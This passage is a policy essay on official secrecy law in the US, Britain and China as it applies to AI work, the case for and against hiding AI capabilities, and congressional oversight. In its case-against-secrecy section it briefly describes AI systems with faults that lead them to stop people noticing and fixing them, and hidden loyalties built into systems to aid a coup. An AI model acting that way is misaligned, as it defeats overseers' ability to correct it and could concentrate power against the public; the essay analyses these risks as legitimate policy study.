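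Several recent changes add to this concern. In October 2025, lawmakers from both parties warned that moves by the defence secretary and the White House budget director would discourage whistleblowing, according to *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025). The average inspector general's office in a cabinet department has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024, according to a study described in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026). House Republicans have proposed abolishing the inspectors general's council. Supporters of that bill have a reasonable complaint, though abolishing the council would not by itself provide a better investigator. Congressional auditors found that the council often missed requirements when it investigated inspectors general, according to *Inspector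 general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026).

An older NSA case shows that people can face prosecution even when an inspector general supports their complaint. In 2002, several former NSA employees and a congressional aide told the Pentagon's inspector general that a surveillance project called Trailblazer was wasting money. The inspector general's report largely supported them. The FBI later searched their homes during a leak investigation, and prosecutors charged Thomas Drake, an NSA official who had helped the inquiry, under the Espionage Act. Drake had also spoken to a reporter, so the complaint was not the only possible reason for the charges. In 2011, prosecutors dropped the original charges and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour.

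Internal channels are therefore most likely to work when the wrongdoer is a contractor or a middle manager whose superiors would want to know. They are least reliable when an agency head or a company's chief executive has personally approved the project, which is likely for the most powerful AI models. Congress could reduce the risk for the engineer in the NSA example by extending the intelligence agencies' anti-reprisal law to cover reports of dangers to national security, and by giving contractors the protection employees already have when they report ordinary mismanagement. She would still need her agency's directions before taking a rejected complaint to Congress.

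## The rules in Britain and China

Neither Britain nor China has a rule quite like the US government control test. British law depends mostly on how a person got the information, so someone who built an AI model without government help can usually talk about it. Chinese law depends more on the subject of the information and the harm its disclosure could do, so private developers are much less certain of their legal position. Neither country gives people who leak state secrets a public interest defence, meaning a right to acquittal if the disclosure did more good than harm.

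### Who the Official Secrets Act covers

The Official Secrets Act 1989 is Britain's main law on leaks. It binds people because of their jobs, so those who "sign the Official Secrets Act" are only acknowledging a duty they already have. Prosecutors have to show that the information concerns one of the Act's subjects, such as intelligence, defence or international relations, whether or not it carries an official marking.

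The strictest rule applies to staff of the intelligence services (MI5, MI6 and the signals agency GCHQ). They commit an offence if they disclose without authority anything they learned at work about the services' activities, even if it is harmless. A false statement also counts if the speaker intends it to be taken as a real disclosure, so a GCHQ engineer could break the law by falsely claiming that a secret model exists.

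A minister can put other people under the same rule by serving them with a written notice. Their work must be connected with the intelligence services, and the minister must think that national security requires the notice. The notice lasts five years and can be renewed. An engineer at an AI company who adapts a model for GCHQ could clearly be given one. She would have to stay silent about what she learned while the notice was in force, even after it ended.

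Other civil servants, members of the armed forces and government contractors have more freedom, because prosecutors must usually show that their disclosure was damaging. Government contractors include the employees of any company that supplies goods or services to ministers or the armed forces. A disclosure about defence is damaging if, for example, it weakens the armed forces or endangers British interests abroad, or would be likely to. A disclosure about intelligence is damaging even if the information only belongs to a class whose disclosure would probably harm the work of the security and intelligence services.

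An army contractor who tells friends that her team has rewritten its image-recognition software in a newer programming language probably does no damage and commits no offence, but a GCHQ employee who said the same about GCHQ's software would commit one. If the contractor added that the model mistakes tractors for tanks, an enemy could use the information, and she would be in serious legal trouble. The damage test would not protect her if she disclosed information from messages that the government had intercepted under a warrant, which could matter to anyone who trains models on them.

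The maximum sentence under the 1989 Act is two years, compared with ten for most of the US offences. Most prosecutions need the attorney general's consent, and *The Official Secrets Acts and Official Secrecy*, an older House of Commons Library briefing, put the number of prosecutions at fewer than one a year. The Act covers disclosures made abroad by British citizens and Crown servants, but generally not by foreign contractors. It might therefore not cover a French engineer who worked on a British defence model and talked about it after returning to Paris.

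### Private AI work in Britain

A developer with no government ties did not get her model through an official position, so the main offences in the 1989 Act do not cover the model. She can still become responsible for secrets that officials share with her. Suppose the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, tells a company in confidence how its model could disable a military network. An employee who repeats this commits an offence if the disclosure is damaging and they had reason to know it would be. The rule does not cover the company's own test results.

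The National Security Act 2023, which replaced Britain's older espionage laws, extends further into private work. Under section 1, a person who obtains or discloses "protected information" can go to prison for life if they know, or ought to know, that their purpose is harmful to the United Kingdom, and they are acting for a foreign power or intend to benefit one. Information is protected if access to it is restricted, or could reasonably be expected to be restricted, to safeguard the country's safety or interests. The government does not have to own the information, so a private company's model weights could qualify. Section 2 sets a maximum sentence of 14 years for taking or disclosing trade secrets on a foreign power's behalf.

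These offences put an employee who copies weights for a foreign state's laboratory at serious risk of prosecution. They do not stop a developer from publishing her own model, and they would not normally apply to someone who reveals a danger to warn the public.

Section 22 of the Patents Act 1977 gives officials a more direct power over private inventions. If a patent application contains information on a subject the government has listed as sensitive, the patent office can forbid the applicant to publish or communicate it. The government must reconsider the ban within nine months of the filing date and at least once a year after that. An applicant who disobeys can get up to two years in prison. As with American secrecy orders, a company that never applies for a patent avoids the risk of a ban. Regulations from 2004 also restrict private people from disclosing uranium enrichment technology,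 but Britain has no equivalent for AI.

### What British staff may tell their families

The 1989 Act has no exception for husbands, wives or parents. In practice, the intelligence services generally let staff tell close family who employs them, but not what they do there. Their recruitment guidance has long told applicants to discuss an application only with a partner or close family member, and only if that person is British.

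This is stricter than the NSA's advice, which lets staff name the agency to friends as well. A British AI researcher with a foreign husband might have to hide a job application from him or ask the recruiters for permission to mention it.

Vetting for other government work is harder to hide. The security questionnaire asks for details about the applicant's partner, and applicants for the highest level of clearance also have a long interview about their finances, relationships and habits. An applicant can reasonably explain to a partner why officials want these details.

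### R v Shayler

David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, gave a newspaper documents and information about the service in 1997. Prosecutors charged him with three offences under the 1989 Act, according to 5RB's *R v Shayler*. He wanted to argue that his disclosures were in the public interest, and that convicting him without hearing this argument would breach his right to freedom of expression.

In *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the Act gave him no such defence. The judges reasoned that the ban on disclosure was not absolute, because Shayler could have taken his concerns to senior officials outside MI5, or asked for permission to publish and challenged a refusal in court. According to LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure*, he was convicted that November and received a six-month sentence.

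The ruling makes sense if the official routes work. If an AI researcher were refused permission to disclose, a judge reviewing the refusal would have to decide whether a secret model was dangerous enough to justify telling the public, and most of the technical evidence would probably come from the agency that built it. The Lords suggested that a security-cleared lawyer could examine very sensitive material on the applicant's behalf. This would help, but the lawyer would also need to understand the model.

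A contractor covered by the damage test is in a slightly better position because she can argue that her disclosure did no harm, though not that its benefits outweighed the harm.

The Lords did not settle whether someone could defend a leak as necessary to save lives, because Shayler's case did not raise the issue. Katharine Gun, a GCHQ translator, planned to use this defence after she leaked an American request for help with spying on United Nations delegations before the Iraq war. Prosecutors dropped her case in 2004, so no court ruled on the defence. An engineer who knew that a model was about to direct a strike at a hospital would have a much stronger claim to it than one who thought the testing standards were too low.

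In 2020 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, recommended a public interest defence and an independent commissioner to investigate complaints. Parliament passed the 2023 Act without either. British employment law does protect workers who report dangers to health and safety through the right channels, which could help staff at a commercial AI company. The protection excludes employees of the intelligence services and anyone who commits a crime by making the disclosure.

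### What counts as a state secret in China

China revised its state secrets law in February 2024, and the new version took effect that May. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) shows the new Chinese text beside the earlier version. The law defines state secrets as matters that affect national security and interests, that officials have identified through a legal procedure, and that only a limited group may know for a limited time. These matters can concern defence, economic development, or science and technology, and the state secrecy bureau can add other subjects.

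China has three levels of classification, as the United States does, and they usually last at most 10, 20 and 30 years. The heads of government bodies and authorised organisations, or people they appoint, make the classification decisions. An organisation that produces something it lacks the authority to classify must protect it first, then immediately ask a higher body to decide.

The law can apply to information that the government does not own or control and did not commission. Most of its procedures apply to state bodies and organisations "involved with state secrets". A start-up training models on public data does not obviously fit that description, but it would as soon as officials decided that it held a secret. Under separate rules on scientific secrets, issued in 2015, individuals must also protect results that may need classifying and submit them for a decision. A lone programmer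 whose model could disable a power grid would therefore have a much weaker case against secrecy in China than in America.

Under Chinese criminal law, a person who gives state secrets or "intelligence" to any foreign organisation or individual can get life imprisonment in very serious cases, or the death penalty if the harm is especially grave. The Supreme People's Court has interpreted "intelligence" to include undisclosed matters that affect national security, even if nobody has classified them. An engineer who described an unpublished model to a colleague abroad could therefore face prosecution. Leaks without a foreign recipient usually carry a maximum of seven years in prison.

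The 2024 law contains no public interest defence. If investigators in a leak case need to know whether something was a state secret, they ask the national or provincial secrecy authorities. In an American Espionage Act trial, the jury usually decides the equivalent question.

### Work secrets and the duties of companies

The 2024 revision also introduced "work secrets" into the state secrets law. These are matters that are not state secrets but would have "certain adverse effects" if disclosed. The term applies to matters that state bodies and organisations handling state secrets produce or obtain in the course of their duties. A ministry's unpublished assessment of a commercial chatbot would probably be a work secret. The closest American equivalent is controlled unclassified information.

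The law leaves the details of work secrets to separate rules, and the law firm Winston & Strawn's *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets* notes that the category is not clearly defined. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the category applies mainly to government bodies, since Chinese civil servants already had a duty to keep work secrets under a 2005 law. This seems right for an ordinary company's own research, but a company that receives a ministry's assessment under a contract would be wise to treat that assessment as protected.

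Companies involved in secret weapons research also need official approval and a secrecy qualification, which the authorities can suspend or revoke. A state body that hires a company for secret work must sign a secrecy agreement with it. Organisations handling secrets must review information before publishing it, and train and monitor their staff. The 2024 revision also requires officials to guard against secrets emerging when someone combines or links data, a risk that also arises in training AI models.

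Companies that run online services must monitor what their users post. If they find a suspected leak, they must stop its transmission, keep records and report it, and officials can order them to delete it. These duties apply even to companies with no secret contracts.

### What Chinese researchers may say, and what happens when they leave

Staff in secret posts must pass a review and sign a secrecy undertaking. The law forbids people to mention state secrets in private contacts or correspondence, with no exception for relatives. It does not prevent a researcher from naming an employer whose identity is public.

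People who leave these posts must return all secret material and go through a cooling-off period, during which they may not take a job or go abroad in breach of the rules. Official guidance has generally set this period at one to two years for staff with ordinary access and three to five years for those with the most access. By the time a machine learning engineer can join a competitor, much of what she knows could be out of date. The duty not to reveal secrets continues after the cooling-off period ends. The law provides for benefits or compensation when secrecy restricts a person's legitimate interests.

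### Travel restrictions on AI researchers

Two rules can stop a Chinese AI researcher from going abroad. Under the state secrets law, people in secret posts need approval to leave the country, and officials must refuse it if the trip would endanger national security or cause major losses to national interests. A newer regulation, announced in July 2026 and in force from 15 September, covers private companies without secret work. It lets the commerce ministry and other departments ban citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security (*Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration*, translated by Sinocism, 2026).

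Song and Guan (2026), lawyers who advise companies on the regulation, write that officials may not impose this ban solely because of a person's occupation or employer, and that it has no fixed maximum length. The authorities must normally give the person written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, but they can withhold this notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation. A researcher might therefore first learn of a ban at the airport. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026) that outsiders will know how broadly China uses the power only once there are cases.

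Other restrictions rest on press reports, mostly from unnamed sources:

- In March 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to *China is keeping its best AI talent to itself via travel restrictions*.
- In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that officials had questioned two co-founders of the AI company Manus about foreign investment rules and then told them not to leave China. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) connects this with Meta's $2 billion purchase of the company.
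- In May, Bloomberg reported that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to travel abroad. Nusca (2026), in *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, noted that it was unclear whether this depended on seniority or role. Some researchers had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.
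- In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a summary in a Taiwanese outlet, added that this was not a complete travel ban and might not apply to every restricted person's family.

The reported approval system is broader than the September regulation because it applies even to people who have broken no rule. If the reports are accurate, officials may be treating some private researchers as people in secret posts, or relying on their employers to cooperate. Song and Guan distinguish between an employer keeping a passport and a formal exit ban, which immigration officers enforce. A researcher whose manager keeps her passport cannot travel abroad, but she may have no written decision to challenge.

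The table compares the main rules in the three countries.

| Question | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials make private AI work secret? | Not by executive order, unless it meets the government control test; nuclear and patent laws go further | Usually not, apart from patent applications and some nuclear technology | Probably, if they decide that disclosure could harm national security or interests |
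| What may a researcher on secret work tell close family? | Usually the employer's name, but no secrets | Usually the employer's name, but no secrets; intelligence applicants may tell only British relatives or partners | The employer's name if it is public, but no secrets |
| Is there a public interest defence for leaks? | No | No | No |
| What is the longest sentence? | Usually 10 years; life or death for the worst espionage | 2 years under the 1989 Act; life for helping a foreign power | Usually 7 years; life or death for the worst disclosures to foreigners |
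| Can secret work restrict foreign travel? | Yes; cleared staff must report trips and may need approval | Yes, through employers' security rules | Yes; staff in secret posts need approval, and press reports describe similar limits on some private AI staff |

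## Arguments for and against keeping an AI capability secret

Officials in the United States, Britain and China can lawfully hide some AI capabilities, and companies can hide much about their own. Whether they should depends partly on what they hide. A laboratory might conceal how a system works, what it can do, or that it exists, and a reason that justifies concealing one of these may not justify concealing another.

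Hiding how a system works is ordinary business for AI companies, and customers can still find out what the models do.

A laboratory can also hide one ability of a publicly known system. A company might sell a chatbot without mentioning that it is very good at breaking into networks. Secrecy makes most sense when an opponent who learned of the ability could defeat it. In the nineteenth century the mathematician Charles Babbage broke the Vigenère cipher but received no credit. Singh, in *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, suggests that the British government kept his breakthrough secret so it could read enemy messages during the Crimean War. An enemy who knew about it could have changed ciphers. By contrast, a model that designs better batteries is just as useful after a rival learns of it.

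Hiding a system's existence is the most drastic form of secrecy, because people who do not know about it cannot ask how it works, test what it does or object to how its owner uses it.

### How GCHQ hid public-key cryptography

One of the best-documented secret discoveries in computing comes from Britain's GCHQ. In the 1960s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which armies and banks delivered by courier. James Ellis worked on this problem at GCHQ. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, including him, thought secure messages obviously needed some shared secret, so nobody had any reason to look for an alternative.

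Ellis changed his mind after finding a wartime report from the Bell telephone company. Its unknown author had proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line and then subtract it, so that an eavesdropper would hear only the noise. The two callers needed no shared secret because the receiver took part in the encryption. In January 1970 Ellis proved that written messages could work the same way, but his proof relied on impossibly large tables of numbers.

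Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, made the idea practical in 1973. In his method, the receiver chooses two large primes, P and Q, and sends out only their product, N. The sender turns a message into a number M, raises M to the power N, divides by N and sends the remainder. With the primes 5 and 7, for example, N is 35 and the message 2 becomes 18. The receiver can easily recover the message using P and Q, but an eavesdropper would have to work out the primes from N, which is extremely hard if they are large enough. Malcolm Williamson, another GCHQ mathematician, soon found a different method.

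GCHQ did not keep this lead for long. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea in 1976, along with a scheme almost identical to one of Williamson's. In April 1977, three researchers at MIT wrote up what became known as RSA. Cocks's method is a special case of RSA, so it had stayed secret for less than three and a half years. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* says Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British work. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted GCHQ's claim to have made the discovery in parallel. GCHQ did not reveal that it had got there first until December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

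GCHQ seems to have gained little from keeping public-key cryptography secret. Ellis argues that, in general, cryptography is most valuable when opponents know as little as possible about it. But according to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*, GCHQ was reluctant to use the method because it was unsure it was foolproof. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, points out that the first military device to use public-key cryptography, a secure telephone, did not appear until the 1980s. GCHQ may have denied the method to other countries for a few years, but it apparently made little use of it in that time.

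Some of GCHQ's reasons for secrecy had little to do with the mathematics. According to LinuxSecurity's *GCHQ's Role In Advancing Public Key Cryptography For Online Security*, it wanted to hide how closely it worked with the NSA. Singh writes that GCHQ was about to reveal the discovery in 1987, when Peter Wright, a retired intelligence officer, published his embarrassing memoir *Spycatcher*. Officials became more cautious and waited another ten years, although the method had been public since 1977.

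Keeping public-key cryptography secret could have done enormous harm if nobody outside GCHQ had discovered it too. It now protects online banking, shopping and messaging, and the NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* describes it as the foundation of secure global communications. Schneier argues that GCHQ never understood what it had, and that nobody there thought of digital signatures, which let people check who sent a message. He overstates this when he claims that the British did not see their discovery as a way to manage keys, since Ellis started from that problem. But Ellis seems to have accepted the broader criticism. According to The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars*, he told Diffie when they met in 1982, "you did more with it than we did".

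This example counts against long secrecy, but it is one case and may be unrepresentative. If GCHQ also made a discovery that no outsider has matched, the public would not know about it.

### Bostrom's analysis of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) was an early attempt to work out how much AI developers should reveal. Bostrom judged openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to make a very advanced AI system do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who control such a system to use it for the common good.

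Bostrom's main worry was that sharing scientific methods and source code would reduce the leading developer's advantage. Suppose a developer needs six months to add and test a safety mechanism after the rest of its system is finished. It has time to do this if it is a year ahead, but a less careful rival might overtake it if it is only one month ahead. A developer would also need a large lead if the safest version of its system were much slower than the unsafe one. Secrecy about methods can therefore make AI safer, but only if the leader uses its advantage to improve safety. It might prefer to extend its lead, and outsiders who know little about the project could not tell.

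He thought openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good" as long as it does not reveal too much else. Openness about a project's goals could build trust, and rivals have less reason to cut corners if they expect to benefit from the winner's success. He found openness about capabilities harder to judge, because it would help society prepare but might also encourage rivals to race.

Bostrom also thought that openness has smaller downsides in the early stages, since the information will probably spread before anyone builds the most dangerous systems. That was a stronger reason to publish in 2017 than it is now. He acknowledged another difficulty, which is that a developer who can stop sharing at any time has not credibly promised to share the benefits.

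### The case for secrecy

The most concrete reason for secrecy is to prevent theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), examines how rivals could steal the methods behind advanced AI. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models. A developer whose methods were a year out of date would need almost three times as much computing power. A thief who steals a model's weights gets one working model, whereas a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The thief still needs enough chips, data and skilled engineers to use the method.

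Methods are also harder to protect than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few secure servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, meetings and employees' memories. Experts at a RAND workshop said that some of the most important ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or party conversation. Cocks's method, for example, takes only a few sentences to explain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain such ideas and describe five levels of protection. The lowest two mostly require ordinary good practice. The highest two could involve isolated, shielded buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication, which would slow their work. RAND takes no position on which methods companies should keep secret.

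There is good evidence that spies are trying to get inside AI companies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer in autumn 2026 for allegedly planting a listening device in a company conference room. The Justice Department alleged that he was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors that people have applied for its jobs under false identities.

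Companies are spending heavily to guard against theft. Ma reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. These figures reflect the companies' concern about theft but don't measure how much has been stolen. The conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who copied files about AI chips, is firmer evidence that valuable information gets out.

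Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, argues in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that the risk of theft is a good reason to guard methods and weights but a weaker reason to hide what a system can do. He expects the Chinese government to learn about an American project's progress whether or not the public does. He cites the Manhattan Project, which he says was a secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, though officials did brief a few congressional leaders in 1944. He told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that it was "quite plausible" that China would steal a leading American company's weights.

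Misuse is another reason to keep methods secret. Some techniques for improving a model after its main training are cheap enough for a small team, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that people could use them to strengthen publicly downloadable models without paying for a full training run. If a published method made an ordinary model competent at designing viruses, nobody could withdraw the method.

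But few AI methods are useful only for harm. Bostrom notes that basic AI research usually produces general techniques, so a laboratory that hid everything with a possible dangerous use would also hide improvements in medicine and computer security. This objection does not apply to a specific recipe for a weapon. The danger of misuse is also little reason to hide that a model has a dangerous ability, if the laboratory withholds the method and controls access to the model.

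A laboratory might nonetheless worry that announcing a capability would help rivals by showing them that it is possible. The GCHQ story lends this some support. Ellis's colleagues had failed for three years to find a practical version of his idea, but Singh writes that Cocks and Williamson each needed less than an hour to find one after they heard about the idea. A rival that knows an approach works can put all its effort there, instead of spreading it over several that might fail.

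However, Cocks and Williamson learned what form a solution should take, as well as that one was possible. Others at GCHQ had known as much without finding the answer, while Diffie and Hellman found their solution without a hint. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also point out that outsiders can sometimes infer a method from a product's behaviour, and give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

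Kokotajlo used to think that announcements would make rivals race harder, but now believes rivals will go almost as fast as they can anyway. This seems plausible for the largest companies and for governments, but less so for a small laboratory, which has limited money, cannot spy on the leaders and might change its plans completely after learning what worked for them. The value of a secret also depends on how long others would take to discover it, which RAND suggests could be anything from weeks to years.

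Finally, some people fear that disclosure would cause panic. If a company announced that its model could break into most banks, customers might rush to withdraw their money before anyone could attack. A related worry is that public debate could hold back useful technology. Bostrom mentions technocrats who think this happened with genetically modified crops in Europe, and who might prefer experts to settle AI policy among themselves.

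A short delay to prepare repairs and clear advice can prevent harm. But people who fear criticism can easily justify secrecy by describing that criticism as panic. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of a very advanced AI project to hide it partly because they fear a public backlash or being shut down. Neither is a good reason to keep people ignorant of a real danger. A leak might cause more panic than an announcement, because it would come without instructions and people would wonder what else the laboratory had hidden.

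### The case against secrecy

Critics of secrecy worry most that too few people would be able to notice mistakes. Kokotajlo makes this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks that in a secret project, only a few dozen people would check whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. He is especially worried about faults that lead an AI system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. If such a system had wide access to the company's computers, one missed fault could be catastrophic.

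Bostrom argues that outsiders might help more with safety than with performance. Developers get frequent, objective feedback on how capable their system is, so they cannot fool themselves about it for long. They have fewer such tests of safety, which leaves more room for wishful thinking and groupthink. Outsiders may also care more about safety, because they do not profit from the system's success.

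But every additional reviewer could leak something, and outsiders who understand a system well enough to make it safer may also learn how to make it more powerful. A laboratory can reduce these risks by inviting a limited number of reviewers from several institutions and letting them work on its premises. Kokotajlo estimates that his proposals would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking safety, but that is a guess. A hundred specialists with good access would probably find more problems than a hundred thousand people reading a summary would.

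Secrecy also leaves the public unprepared. Schools might need to change their exams, hospitals to replace old software, and legislators to write rules, all of which take longer than releasing a model. In 2025 Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after achieving it, and expected longer gaps for the most powerful systems. Recent reports of unreleased company models make this concern more immediate.

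People can prepare without knowing a system's method, so this argument applies mainly to hidden abilities and hidden systems. But a vague warning may not help them. A small hospital that hears that "AI can now break much of the world's software" will not know what to do unless someone also tells it which machines to disconnect or update first. Criminals will also learn from the warning that there are flaws to find.

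A secret capability could also give a few people too much power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought. Anyone trying to seize a country today needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do those people's work, that protection would disappear. The report identifies three main dangers: AI systems loyal to a single leader, hidden loyalties built into a system, and exclusive access to powerful abilities such as cyberattack, strategy and weapons design. Secrecy makes hidden loyalties harder to find and helps a group keep exclusive access. The proposed safeguards include audits for hidden loyalties and wider sharing of powerful capabilities, so that no single group controls them all.

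Kokotajlo adds that the leaders of a secret project would have good reason to bring in the president. Otherwise, if an employee revealed the project, the White House might shut it down. A president who was already involved might instead treat the employee as a traitor. Government knowledge of a project is therefore a weak check on power if only a few officials have it.

One objection is that competition will prevent anyone from getting so far ahead. Someone replying to *speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that a sudden secret jump in AI is likely, because such valuable technology should attract many competitors. Competition makes a coup less likely, but a short lead might be enough for someone who already commands an army or a police force.

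Sharing powerful AI widely has its own dangers. Bostrom warns that if some technologies make attack much easier than defence, a world with many independent owners will eventually include one who uses them destructively. His warning is a strong argument against distributing a model that can design a dangerous virus, but not against telling a legislature that the model exists. Disclosure alone would not prevent a coup, because the legislature would also need the authority and expertise to act.

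Secrecy can also make rivals assume the worst. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rapidly built more of its own. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a few. A government that knows a rival has a secret AI project but doesn't know what it has achieved may likewise speed up its own work and skip safety tests. It might even consider an attack if it feared the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

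Openness would not always calm a rival. If the secret system is far ahead, the truth could be more frightening than the rumours, and the rival may dismiss reassurances it cannot check. Information about safety measures and intended uses, especially if outsiders can verify it, is therefore more likely to help than high test scores.

### Example: a model that finds software flaws

Suppose a company has an unreleased model that can find serious flaws in widely used software. In its first week, the model finds several hundred, including some in operating systems, web browsers and hospital equipment. The table shows what each side might reasonably want the company to do.

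| Who should be told | Case for secrecy | Case for openness |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the affected software | Details of their own flaws at once, but not how the company found them | The same details at once, with a warning that an AI model found them and that many more may follow |
| The government's cyber defence agency | The model's ability and the worst flaws, at once | The same, with full test results |
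| Outside safety researchers | A few vetted specialists, before the company uses the model more widely | Many researchers, with monitored access, within weeks |
| Other AI developers | Nothing until they are close to the same ability | The ability and useful safety measures, within weeks |
| The public | Each flaw after its repair; the ability only when the company releases the model or a rival matches it | The ability within weeks; each flaw after its repair, or sooner if nobody can repair it |

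Both sides would tell the software makers about the flaws immediately, because only the makers can repair most of them, and neither would publish a list of unrepaired flaws. Both would also withhold the weights. Kokotajlo wants to keep the weights from terrorists, though he thinks the public should know what the latest systems can do. Nobody needs to know the training method to install an update, so the company could keep that secret too.

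The main disagreement is about when to reveal that a model can find software flaws. The best reason to wait is that criminals who hear about it may start looking for the same flaws with their own models. But the company could not hide the ability for long if it warned hundreds of software makers at once. Their engineers would notice that the company had suddenly become much better at finding flaws, and some would guess why. Many widely used programs also depend on a few volunteers, who would need to explain to their employers or funders why they had months of urgent work.

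The company should therefore probably announce the ability within a few weeks, after warning the makers of the most important software but before they have fixed every flaw. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. That may be too short for a small team that receives fifty reports at once, so the company could extend the deadline for particular flaws without delaying its general announcement.

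Access for outside researchers is harder to arrange. Kokotajlo proposes that once AI reaches a certain level, companies should let at least ten thousand outsiders use every model they still use internally, under heavy monitoring. That would be risky with this model because a single dishonest researcher could copy the details of a valuable software flaw before anyone noticed. The company could start with a few dozen known specialists, let them test the model on old software whose flaws are already public, and admit more people as repairs progressed.

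Some flaws will never be repaired. The maker of an old hospital infusion pump may have gone bankrupt, for example, leaving nobody to write an update. Under strict secrecy, hospitals would keep using the pump, and their patients would be safe only until an attacker found the flaw too. The company that found the flaw should tell the health authorities first, then warn hospitals to disconnect the pump from their networks or replace it, without explaining how to attack it.

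An intelligence agency with the same model might prefer to tell nobody and use the flaws to spy on other countries. This is the strongest case for hiding an ability completely, because the targets could repair their software if they knew. But the agency's own country probably runs the same programs, so its hospitals and banks would stay vulnerable. Whether secrecy is worth this risk depends largely on how soon someone else will find the flaws. Outsiders matched Cocks's method in less than three and a half years without AI, and an agency should expect much less time if its rivals have similar models.

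## How secret government AI capabilities and rules are overseen

US law requires agencies to tell some outsiders, mostly members of Congress, about their secret work. Inspectors general can also investigate a secret AI system, and judges may hear about one if somebody brings a case. Congress wrote most of these rules before modern AI existed, so they depend on what an agency does, such as spying or building a weapon, not on how capable its software is.

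### What agencies must tell Congress

The House and Senate each have an intelligence committee, an armed services committee and an appropriations committee, which controls spending. The table shows the main secret activities that the executive branch must report to them.

| Secret activity | Who in Congress hears about it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Significant intelligence activity | The intelligence committees | Before it begins |
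| Covert action (influencing events abroad while hiding the US role) | The intelligence committees, or only eight leaders if the president finds the circumstances extraordinary | Normally before it begins |
| Pentagon special access programme | The armed services and appropriations committees | 30 days before it begins, then every year |
| The same, if the defence secretary waives the usual report | The chair and senior minority member of each of those committees | The secretary can also waive the 30-day wait |
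| Sensitive military cyber operation | The armed services and appropriations committees | Within 48 hours |

Suppose an agency has a model that can break into foreign phone networks without human help. If the NSA plans to use it to collect messages, the intelligence committees should hear about the plan before collection starts. If the CIA wants to use it to secretly shut down a foreign bank, the president must approve a covert action in writing. If the agency has finished the model but not used it, Congress might see only a line in a classified budget.

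The biggest gap in congressional oversight is upgrades to existing AI systems. A new spy satellite costs billions of dollars, so the committees are very likely to notice it. But an agency could make a licensed commercial model much better at hacking with a few weeks of extra training, inside a programme that Congress approved years ago. The law requires agencies to report "significant" activities but doesn't define them by capability, and the agency is the first to judge whether an activity qualifies. A 2024 law requires the Pentagon to report on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves, but it would not cover a model that analyses intelligence.

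Eight congressional leaders hear about the most sensitive covert actions: the top Democrat and Republican in each chamber and on each intelligence committee. They generally cannot discuss them with their staff. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few members told about a secret surveillance programme, wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate it without advice. A leader told about a secret AI model would have the same problem, because even specialists disagree about whether a given safety test is adequate. A waiver for a special access programme similarly limits the information to a handful of people.

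Members of Congress who object can question officials in private, try to cut the funding or ask for declassification. The Justice Department's summary of a public records lawsuit, *Project for Priv. & Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. ODNI* (2025), describes a letter in which Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich asked for a quick declassification review of a report on CIA activities. The public can read the letter only with passages blacked out, partly because the senators quoted from the report.

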